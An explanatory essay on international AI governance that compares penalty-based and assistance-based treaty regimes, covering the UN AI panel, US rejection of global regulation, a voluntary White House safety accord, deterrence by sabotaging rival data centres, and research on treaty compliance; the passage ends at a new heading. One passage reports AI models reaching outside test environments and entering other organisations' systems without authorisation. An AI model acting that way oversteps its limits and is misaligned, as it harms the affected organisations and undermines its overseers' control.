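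The members can then tighten the rules as they gain experience. The ozone convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by the same date. But the scientific evidence on ozone became much stronger between 1985 and 1987, so the convention alone doesn't explain the Protocol. The Paris Agreement on climate change also relies on repeated reports and reviews.

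### Framework conventions and overlapping bodies

The closest AI equivalent is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that this may be the most workable way to govern AI internationally. States could agree on a broad scope now and add rules as they learned more, instead of negotiating an unrelated treaty for each problem.

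They also warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They propose a hybrid that would cover AI broadly but include, from the start, specific duties and ways to implement them on issues where states already agree. This would avoid an empty first treaty, but the most disputed issues, such as limits on frontier development, would still have to wait for a protocol that the leading states might never sign.

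The Carnegie Endowment expects a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, which would not need even a framework convention. It thinks this arrangement suits AI because different bodies can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Each body can choose members to fit its task, so a dispute in one need not stop the others. The bodies can also begin with non-binding agreements, which are quicker to make than treaties. But the arrangement can leave gaps and duplicate work, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that it can fragment badly when major powers disagree, as it has in cyberspace.

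Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue in *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) that countries don't need identical rules. They analysed 327 documents on AI published between 2015 and 2024 by the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific groupings, ASEAN and APEC. They used a language model to code the themes, then checked its coding by hand. All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and gender equality, but chose different tools, a pattern the researchers call "functional equivalence". To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC used supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union promised datasets that better represented Africans.

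They also describe building members' capacity as the enforcement mechanism, with peer support in place of sanctions. But official documents show what governments planned or promised, and can't establish that different tools produced the same results. The shared themes also include little that would require a state to hold back its own frontier developers, and agreement on education is weak evidence that states would agree to do so.

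### What the UN had produced by late 2026

The UN has built the first parts of such a system. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to the UN. The panel's mandate is strictly scientific and non-political, and it can give governments a common account of the risks but has no power to inspect a developer or judge a state.

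The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). A comprehensive report is due in 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's view that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until it is conclusive. This dilemma complicates any approach that tightens rules only as knowledge improves.

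The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and 163 national delegations. By either count, far more states took part than in the Council of Europe's convention, but attending did not commit them to anything.

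In September, the co-chairs published a summary that listed four areas of emerging agreement. The UN describes them as AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for international cooperation. Closing gaps and international cooperation fit the managerial approach well. The area of human rights shows that a chairs' summary is not an agreement among states. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, although the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. It also found little about which forum should deal with risks to peace and security. Access to the technology was the most common theme.

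By mid-November, the panel had also begun to publish briefs on particular topics, and two new co-chairs were preparing for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, in time for a UN review in September 2027. The first co-chairs had acknowledged that states still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The UN process had therefore produced shared evidence and a place to talk, but no duty to report on frontier models and no review of individual states.

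### When cheating pays

Defenders of penalties reply that help and discussion work best for coordination problems, where each state wants to follow the common rule as long as the others do. Airlines, for example, gain nothing from using radio procedures that foreign airports don't understand. A common format for reporting AI accidents might work the same way. But a state that secretly skips expensive safety tests, or trains a forbidden model, gains from breaking the rule while others keep it. Clearer wording and more inspectors don't remove this temptation, and Downs and colleagues expected it to grow as rules required larger changes in states' behavior.

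Chayes and Chayes thought people had overestimated free-riding. A state that gains more from its own restraint than it loses will continue even if others defect. In the ten-state example, a state lost 3 units by testing and got back only 1, but a state that expected to suffer 4 of the 10 units of damage itself would test anyway. This helps only where states expect to suffer enough of the damage themselves, and some may not.

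They also accepted that some cases had needed coercion. Years of appeals failed to bring Japan into a temporary halt to whaling, and it joined only after the United States threatened trade sanctions. In the 1970s, American pressure ended plans for nuclear reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan. A dispute over frontier AI would look more like these cases than like a late report on chlorofluorocarbons.

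A state's interests can change. Preparing for negotiations and reviews brings more ministries, scientists and outside groups into the decision, some of whom have different priorities from the officials who began it. Environmental and scientific agencies, as well as the commerce and energy departments, had to clear the American position on the ozone convention. A government that starts by wanting the fastest possible AI development might come to see an accident at home as the larger threat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* makes the related argument that shared scientific assessments can stimulate collective action, provided scientists find them credible and governments see them as legitimate.

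Review can also build support for penalties, because members are more likely to back a penalty if they have seen the evidence and heard the accused state's excuses fail. In the 1980s, the United States challenged a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States never seriously pursued withdrawal from the treaty during the dispute, but it did apply some pressure by linking the matter to progress on future arms agreements.

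This process may be too slow for AI. Thirteen years passed between the first policy meeting on ozone in 1977 and the agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons. Xinhua quotes Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, warning that AI's capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. If a regime needed a decade to earn its members' trust, the developments it was meant to control could happen first.

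### What this view predicts for AI

If the managerial school is right, most breaches of AI rules will involve late reports, disputed definitions or failures by weak regulators, and they will become less common when members receive help. The school also expects regimes that start with reporting to acquire deeper duties over time, even without penalties. The UN's common understandings in 2027 will be an early test of this prediction. If the agreed priorities never lead to duties, that would count against it.

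If this view is right, treaties without penalties should attract more of the states that host frontier developers, as well as more states overall. After joining, those states should comply even with burdensome rules. The United States and China have enough experts and money to comply, so their breaches should come mainly from unclear rules or unrealistic deadlines. The hardest breach to explain on this view would be a secret training run by either country that broke a clear limit it had accepted and had been given time to meet.

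## The case against a global regulator

Advocates of penalties and advocates of help both want a global AI regime but disagree about how to make it work. Others oppose one, either because they think a global regulator would do more harm than the risks it was meant to control or because they think rival powers would never accept it. The US government has openly rejected the idea since 2025, and its refusal matters more than most because the leading developers are mainly American.

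### What the US government has said

At a UN Security Council session on AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He added that "bureaucratic management" was not the way to a flourishing future. In the UN's disarmament committee that year, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and insisted that AI governance respect national sovereignty. It offered to work with other countries on innovation, but not on restrictions it thought unnecessary.

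President Trump repeated the position in November 2026 in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies. In *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would also cover national rules. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

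Trump did not reject all cooperation. When he met Xi Jinping that day, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Earlier summits in 2026 had produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

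Part of the American case is that the danger is smaller than others think. In his Security Council speech, Kratsios described existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. If he is right, the ten-state example overstates the benefit of testing. In that example, each state's testing cost 3 units and saved the group 10. If it saved the group only 2, a penalty that made all ten states test would leave every state worse off, and a state that refused to test would not be free-riding.

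This argument depends on the size of the risk, which other governments estimate differently. Several American developers have disclosed that their models reached outside their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation in four cases. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they make it harder to treat loss of control as purely speculative.

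### Sovereignty and the American lead

A global regulator might order an American company to delay a model that American law allowed it to release. American voters could not remove the officials responsible, and American courts might have no power to review the order. A government that sees AI as central to its economy and defence would concede much more by accepting this authority than by accepting foreign rules on, say, aircraft radios.

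Supporters of a regime reply that states consent to treaties and can usually withdraw from them. This reply becomes less convincing as the penalties increase, because a government that came to think the rules were harmful could still formally leave but would face penalties for doing so.

A better reply is that a regime does not need a central authority. In Nordhaus's climate club, each member taxes imports at its own border. Each member of an AI regime could similarly license its own developers and decide whether to trade with outsiders. The international body would do little more than certify who met the standard. This answers the objection to centralised control, but perhaps not the broader American objection to "global governance".

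The other loss would be strategic. *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's AI action plan, treats "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. A limit that applies equally to everyone can still hurt the leader more than its rivals. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both countries agree to stop at the same level of capability. The Americans would reach that level first and stop, and the Chinese would catch up six months later. Inspections could also expose technical secrets. Some supporters of strict limits concede both points but accept these harms because they think a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

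### Relative gains

Even an agreement that benefits both sides may fail if one gains more than the other. A state that fears its rival may care less about its own gain than about what the rival could do with a larger one. The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, expressed this with a simple formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state minds its partner getting a larger payoff. The value of *k* is higher between rivals than between allies, and higher when the gains could be turned into military power.

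Suppose an AI agreement would be worth 4 units to the United States and 7 to China, compared with no agreement. The table shows how the United States would value this agreement with and without a transfer of 1 unit from China, perhaps through a trade concession.

| *k* | Gains of 4 and 7 | Gains of 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −8.0 | 1.0 |

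At *k* = 1.5, the United States refuses an agreement that would leave it 4 units better off. This is a problem for the strategy of rewards and penalties as presented earlier, because the examples assumed that each state considers only its own payoff. A reward that also strengthens a rival may discourage a state from joining.

The table also shows that concern about relative gains doesn't rule out agreements, though it limits them to fairly even ones. A modest transfer can sometimes close enough of the gap, but it has to be something the two sides can trade. If each side most wants to be ahead, no transfer can satisfy both, and in the extreme case where each cares only about the gap, anything that pleases one displeases the other.

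Duncan Snidal (1991) gave a different reply in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, arguing that concern about relative gains matters less as the number of similar states grows. When many states are involved, one that refuses a good deal because its partner would gain more falls behind all the others that accept. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, where two states lead and watch each other closely.

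Catastrophic risk is harder to fit into the realist argument. A state that cared only about its position relative to its rival would be indifferent to a disaster that harmed both equally, and it is hard to believe that any government is. The Cold War rivals agreed to freeze their land-based missile launchers, but this is better evidence that rivals can agree to keep their current positions than that the leading state will give up its lead.

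### A regulator with too much power

Nuclear inspectors deal with a limited set of materials and facilities, whereas AI is a general technology used in medicine, banking, journalism, research and war. Officials who could decide which models anyone may train or release would have some influence over all these fields. If a government or faction captured the regulator, it could block its rivals' systems while permitting its own. People can sometimes escape a bad national regulator by moving or buying from abroad, but they could not escape a global one.

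American officials worry that China could capture a global regulator. CSIS points out that the US AI action plan includes a policy of countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. A Chinese official could likewise complain about American influence over a body that depended on American chips and expertise.

Designers could reduce the danger by giving the regulator a narrow task, such as checking only the largest training runs, and by letting members appeal its decisions. Opponents doubt the task would stay narrow, since the regulator might reinterpret its own powers, as the International Monetary Fund's board did.

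The comparison also has to include the power that would exist without a regulator. A few companies already decide what the most capable models may do. If one state achieved the dominance that the American plan calls for, people elsewhere would have less say over its conduct than over a regulator in which their governments had a vote. Avoiding a global regulator therefore doesn't avoid concentrated power, though this doesn't show that such a regulator would be safe.

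### Rules that favour incumbents or outlast their reasons

Much of the cost of following a rule is the same for large and small companies. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but half for one that takes in $100 million. Large companies may therefore welcome strict rules, especially if they help to write them. The rules could exempt small developers, but new competitors would then face the full cost just as they began to catch up.

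Early rules may also be wrong. Suppose a treaty covered only models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. If better methods later made smaller models dangerous, the treaty would not cover them, but it would still burden large models that turned out to be harmless. A legislature can amend its own law, but changing a treaty may require the consent of many governments, some of which benefit from the mistake. Countries with different rules can also learn from each other's results, which they could not do under a single global rule.

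These are good reasons to keep technical details out of a treaty and let a standing body revise them. But that gives the body more discretion, which strengthens the concern that a global regulator would be too powerful. Opponents can fairly say that a regime would have to trade off this risk against the risk of outdated rules.

### The White House accord

Some opponents of a global regulator still want some oversight of AI. The US administration's main alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

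Mascellino describes four layers of safeguards. Each company is to

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and make sure that problems are fixed

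The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The original text gave no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since set some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to convene the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

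The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignored the accord. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, argued that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the audits but wanted auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders.

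The accord's supporters can point to its speed. If the six leading firms meet their deadlines, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing. The UN's scientific panel was still working on its first comprehensive report ten months after its members were appointed. The signatories also had to give up less sovereignty and fewer secrets than they would under international inspection, and the accord's measures could still become law later.

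But the accord has the weaknesses that critics expect of a global regime. The incumbents write the standards, so the rules may protect them. A company that keeps its promises may also lose ground to one that doesn't, which is the free-riding problem on a smaller scale. The accord relies on reputation to solve this problem, at least until Congress acts.

### National law

A national law could add the missing penalties without a global regulator. Courts could fine a company or stop a release, and voters could replace the politicians who wrote the rules. The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework for AI, but it was not yet law in July. Some supporters of national rules also want like-minded countries to cooperate. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Washington suggested such cooperation as an alternative to the UN.

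But an American law can't make a Chinese developer test its models, so some opponents of a regulator rely on threats for the most dangerous cases.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known version is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect that a state close to dominating the world through AI would frighten its rivals into stopping it. The rivals might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each state would know this in advance and so would not try to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the major powers.

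Deterrence needs no treaty and no authority above the states. It relies for restraint on the same fear of relative losses that makes agreements difficult. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine it with investment in domestic industry and measures to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists.

Whether the threat deters depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose dominance is worth *G*, the attempt costs *K*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and does further damage *D*. A state gains nothing by trying if

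(1 − *s*)*G* < *K* + *sD*

With *G* = 10, *K* = 2 and *D* = 8, sabotage must succeed more than about 44 percent of the time. If dominance is worth 100 instead of 10, the figure rises to about 91 percent. The threat of sabotage therefore has to be most reliable when a state expects to gain the most from winning.

There are reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would be such a reliable deterrent. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI capabilities improve gradually, and rivals may disagree about when ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. Acting too early would mean attacking civilian industry, but waiting could leave them too late to stop the bid. Data centres can be hidden, hardened or spread out. Destroying one also leaves intact the researchers' knowledge and perhaps copies of the model, so sabotage may only delay a project.

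The threat must also be believable. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, which might retaliate. Cyberattacks are less dangerous, but the damage they do is easier to repair. If sabotage became routine, each side might mistake an accident for an attack.

Defenders of deterrence can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to make the threats clear and predictable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These precautions are sensible, but two rivals that agree on forbidden projects and let each other check for them have begun to build a small regime. Deterrence may be better understood as one way to enforce such an agreement than as a replacement for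 it.

### What would change opponents' minds

Opponents object for different reasons, so different evidence would change their minds. Someone who rejects a regime because they think the risk is small should reconsider after a serious accident, or after repeated tests in which models resisted control in ways that developers couldn't correct. Someone who fears losing the American lead might accept limits if China caught up. The objection to inspections would weaken if a trial showed that inspectors could confirm what a data centre was doing without learning any secrets.

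If audits under the accord find serious faults and the companies delay models to fix them, opponents will have a good argument that voluntary commitments can work. That argument will be much harder to make if companies miss the deadlines or release models despite their auditors' warnings, and face no consequences.

Evidence that AI is dangerous is unlikely on its own to persuade people who fear a global regulator's power, because greater danger would also give the regulator a reason to demand more power. They would want to see an international body that was able to stop a powerful member's dangerous project and still kept to its original task for many years.

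## Do penalties make treaties work? Comparisons and experiments

Advocates of penalties and advocates of help both argued from treaties they had picked to make a point. Downs and colleagues used examples about warships and oil tankers, and Chayes and Chayes used examples about radars and ozone reports. Other researchers have compared many treaties at once, or run experiments that randomly assign who faces a penalty. The results of both methods depend less on which examples a researcher picks.

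### The largest comparison

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, the first attempt to pool the quantitative research on whether treaties work. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to pool. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

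The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows, torture and child labour. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The team then averaged the results by policy area and used a regression to look for features that the more successful treaties shared.

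A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, but not how large it is. Suppose two studies both find that a treaty raised trade by 10 percent. If the standard error is 5 percentage points in the first study and 2.5 in the second, the Z-statistics are 2 and 4. The pooled results can therefore show which kinds of treaty have a detectable effect, but not how much trade they create or how much pollution they prevent.

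Only trade and finance treaties had consistently positive results. In the other five areas (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the pooled effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That could mean the treaties failed or that there was too little evidence to detect a success. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many of these treaties may have had too little rigorous study, which their paper's title doesn't convey.

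The success of trade treaties is also less uniform than the pooled result suggests. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates, from 71 papers, of the effect of the World Trade Organization and its predecessor on trade. Some estimates were positive and others negative, and they varied widely in size and statistical significance.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four kinds of provision. Transparency provisions require members to share information, oversight provisions let someone monitor them, complaint provisions settle grievances, and enforcement provisions punish breaches. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement provisions were associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman concluded that new treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without them. By that standard, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which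 has no penalties, is unlikely to be worth the effort.

### How much evidence there is on enforcement

That conclusion rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many in each group had enforcement provisions:

| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Positive |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant effect |
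| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No significant effect in any of the four areas |

Outside trade and finance, the comparison covers two treaties with enforcement and 31 without. Both treaties with enforcement are environmental, so anything else that set them apart could explain their better results. For example, they might have covered easier problems, or ones that governments had already begun to solve.

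The comparison is more balanced for trade and finance treaties, of which nine had enforcement and eleven did not. Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that these treaties worked with or without enforcement, so the data showed no benefit from formal penalties in the area where one would have been easiest to detect.

Even a trade treaty without formal penalties may expose members who break it to punishment. The study counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence. But a government can respond to a broken trade deal by raising its own tariffs, without any such authority. The project's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had described enforcement more broadly, to include pressure that states apply themselves, such as "naming and shaming".

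Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to have larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large forums weaken a treaty's terms to satisfy everyone, though Poirier acknowledged that small groups may also consist of countries that already agree. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations did better than those negotiated through UN agencies, perhaps partly because they covered different subjects. A small AI agreement among the states with frontier developers would resemble the more successful treaties. However, the review included only treaties with more than two countries, so it offers no direct evidence about a deal between the United States and China.

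### States choose what they sign

A deeper problem with all these comparisons is selection bias, because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose that, with or without a treaty, 50 governments would follow a rule 90 percent of the time and another 50 would follow it only 30 percent of the time. If only the first 50 sign, members will comply 60 percentage points more often than non-members, even though the treaty has changed nothing.

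Negotiators also choose where to include penalties. If they agree to strong penalties only where cooperation is already easy, enforcement will look more effective than it is. But they may instead reserve penalties for the rules that states are most tempted to break, as Downs and colleagues recommended. Suppose a penalty raises compliance with a difficult rule from 40 to 70 percent, while states follow an easy rule 90 percent of the time without one. Comparing the two rules would make the penalty appear to reduce compliance by 20 points. Because the bias can run in either direction, researchers can't correct for it just by subtracting a fixed amount from the apparent benefit of enforcement.

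Human rights treaties show how hard the results are to interpret. Hoffman and colleagues found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggested that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, expecting few consequences for breaking them. If so, the bad results may be partly due to which governments signed. One study of the Convention against Torture found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, but another found that they were more likely to.

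A treaty can also look effective when it isn't because each country's data change little from year to year. A state that has ratified a treaty usually remains a member, and a government that respects rights one year will probably do so the next. Thirty years of data from one country are therefore much less informative than thirty independent cases. Chilton and Posner warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) that researchers who overlook this may wrongly conclude that a treaty has improved human rights.

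### The dispute over the IMF's rule

The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's effect from the choice to join it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A state that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for things like imports and interest, known as current account payments. Members can put off accepting the article, so researchers can compare members that have accepted it with those that haven't.

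Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of this difference arose because governments that accepted the rule were already inclined to follow it. She modelled the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, allowing unmeasured influences such as political will to affect both, and estimated an effect of 13 points. She concluded that the treaty served mainly to identify governments that would comply and did little to constrain them.

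Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and constrain them after they join. Such a government may later face a crisis in which restrictions are tempting. If it has staked its reputation on a formal promise, it has more reason to resist them than an equally well-meaning government that made no such promise.

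They also found that selection explained little of the gap between the two estimates. Von Stein had changed several things at once, including how the model handled time. When they ran her model, the effect for a country one year past its last restriction was 16.4 points without the correction for selection and 12.9 with it. Their more technical objection was that one of her variables identified signatories almost perfectly, which made the model's estimates unreliable.

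They matched each signatory with a similar country that had not signed. They followed 66 signatories for six years each, from four years before signing to the year after, and compared them with 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign. They required an exact match on how often a country had imposed restrictions during the first four years, and a close match on its estimated probability of signing. To capture political will, they also considered whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital, belonged to the world trade regime and was democratic.

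| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched countries, year of signing | 17.7 | −0.7 to 35.6 |
| Matched countries, year after signing | 24.2 | 3.9 to 43.1 |

The second result is close to Simmons's original estimate, but its interval also includes von Stein's. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences. Between 19 and 24 of the 66 signatories had no good match, depending on how the researchers filled in missing data. These were probably among the countries most inclined to sign, since the average estimated probability of signing fell from 43 percent for all signatories to about 33 percent for those in one matched sample.

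Even von Stein's lower figure would be a substantial effect. On the smallest estimates that Simmons and Hopkins considered, a country that had recently imposed restrictions had a 24 percent chance of imposing them again if it had not signed and an 11 percent chance if it had. The IMF evidence therefore gives some support to the view that a formal promise can change behaviour.

This is much weaker evidence about penalties, because it compares members with non-members rather than rules with and without punishment. Simmons and Hopkins attributed the effect to reputation. That partly supports the managerial school, since no formal sanction was needed, but a government that fears losing investors' confidence is still acting to avoid harm. Reputation also works best when others can see the breach. Traders and banks notice when a government blocks payments, but they might never learn of a secret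 training run.

### Effects that come before the law

Hoffman and colleagues found the largest effects in studies that measured a treaty's impact from when states signed it. Effects were much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from entry into force, according to Democracy Without Borders. Hoffman's team took this as evidence of socialization, meaning that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal or expected. If they are right, the meetings and publicity around a treaty might matter more than its later legal force.

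Another explanation, which *Before Ratification* argues for, is that states may change their policies early to make sure a treaty takes effect. A government that needs a partner country to ratify a treaty can adopt policies that benefit the groups in that country whose support is decisive. It does so to gain the treaty's benefits, and its norms need not have changed.

Early compliance also distorts the measurements. Suppose a state signs a treaty in 2020, changes its law the same year, and sees the treaty enter into force in 2023. A study that compares the state's conduct before and after 2023 will find no effect, even if the state changed its law only because of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins made a similar point about Article VIII, although in one of their matched samples, the rate at which signatories imposed restrictions fell only from 70.5 percent to 65.9 percent over the four years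 before signing.

If socialization is responsible, the UN's annual dialogue on AI could change states' behaviour even if it never produces a treaty. But if states act early to secure benefits they expect from a treaty, a dialogue that offers no such benefits will have much less effect.

### Experiments with penalties and review

Experiments can avoid selection bias by randomly assigning people to different rules. Players who can penalise free-riders are then, on average, no more cooperative to begin with than players who can't, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in later cooperation to the rules.

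In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, players coordinated more reliably when they agreed to link trade to contributions to a public good. This suggests that it matters who imposes a penalty. One player acting alone may start a trade conflict without persuading anyone to contribute. A state that restricted AI trade on its own could have the same difficulty, even if its restriction was as severe as a treaty's.

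More cooperation doesn't always leave people better off. In a climate-club experiment from Bologna, cooperation rose but total surplus, the players' combined gain, did not.

The earlier ten-state example shows how this can happen. If no state restrains itself, the ten states get 30 units in total, and each state that restrains itself adds 7. Suppose five join and five stay out. Each member imposes a loss of 0.4 on each outsider, each outsider retaliates in kind, and a state loses 0.3 for every penalty it imposes, including in retaliation. Each of the 25 pairs of members and outsiders then loses 1.4 units, for a total of 35, which cancels the 35 units gained from restraint. If all ten joined, there would be nobody to penalise and the total would be 100. Losses from penalties are therefore largest when only half the states join, and a test that measures only cooperation will not capture them.

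Evidence from real trade agreements is less favourable to linkage than evidence from the laboratory. In *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements*, Francois (2024) examined clauses on labour, the environment and human rights, using data from more than 120 countries over several decades. Francois compared countries that accepted such clauses with a weighted mix of others that had followed a similar path beforehand. The study distinguished enforceable from non-binding clauses, but found no evidence that the provisions improved labour or civil rights. The results for the environment were mixed.

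One possible reason is that governments rarely expect a trading partner to use these clauses. Exporters and investors may lobby against imposing a penalty that the treaty permits, whereas players in a laboratory face no such pressure. The findings on trade clauses therefore don't show that a credible trade penalty would fail, but they are a reason not to assume that a penalty is credible just because a treaty makes it enforceable.

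An experiment from Kassel tested "pledge and review", the main alternative to penalties and the approach of the Paris Agreement. Under this approach, participants announce what they intend to contribute and the others examine their pledges. Review changed the pledges more than it changed actual contributions. Reviewing AI safety commitments might similarly produce more ambitious promises without much more testing.

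Experience with actual treaties supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Pledge and Review* concludes from other regimes that review alone gives states few incentives to change policy significantly, and that its effect depends heavily on the political context. It suggests that active involvement by groups outside government could help, but that the Paris Agreement's review mechanisms alone are unlikely to make climate policies ambitious enough.

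This counts against relying on review when states are tempted to free-ride. It counts less against the broader managerial approach, which also offers training, money and clearer rules, because players in a laboratory don't need these to contribute.

The games also leave out much of what would make penalties hard to use for AI. Players risk modest sums, and they know what cooperation is worth because the experimenter tells them. None can gain a lasting military advantage by defecting. The experiments are good evidence that penalties can change people's incentives as the theory predicts, but weak evidence that governments would agree to such penalties or impose them.

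### What would settle the question

The ideal study would apply the same rule to many states and randomly choose which ones faced a penalty. No treaty has been designed this way. The closest substitute would be a treaty that gained or lost a penalty for a reason unrelated to its members' willingness to comply, while its other terms stayed the same. Researchers could then compare the affected members with similar states that the change did not reach.

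Studies of whether penalties work would need evidence of what states did, not only what they reported, since a penalty also gives states a reason to hide their breaches. They would also have to keep track of states that left. Suppose four of a treaty's ten members cheat. If a new penalty drives those four out, compliance among members rises from 60 to 100 percent, although no state has changed its behaviour.

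An AI regime could produce some of this evidence itself. It might introduce penalties for late accident reports at different times for different members, in random order, and check the reports against independent records. With several dozen members, this could show whether penalties improved routine compliance and whether helping members comply worked as well as penalizing them.

The same method would not work for limits on the most capable models. Only a few states host the leading developers, and the answer depends mostly on how two of them would behave. An average across a hundred other governments can't show that, and neither can a game played by students. More useful evidence will probably come from cases where a regime tried to make a powerful member give up something it valued.

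## What the trade regime shows

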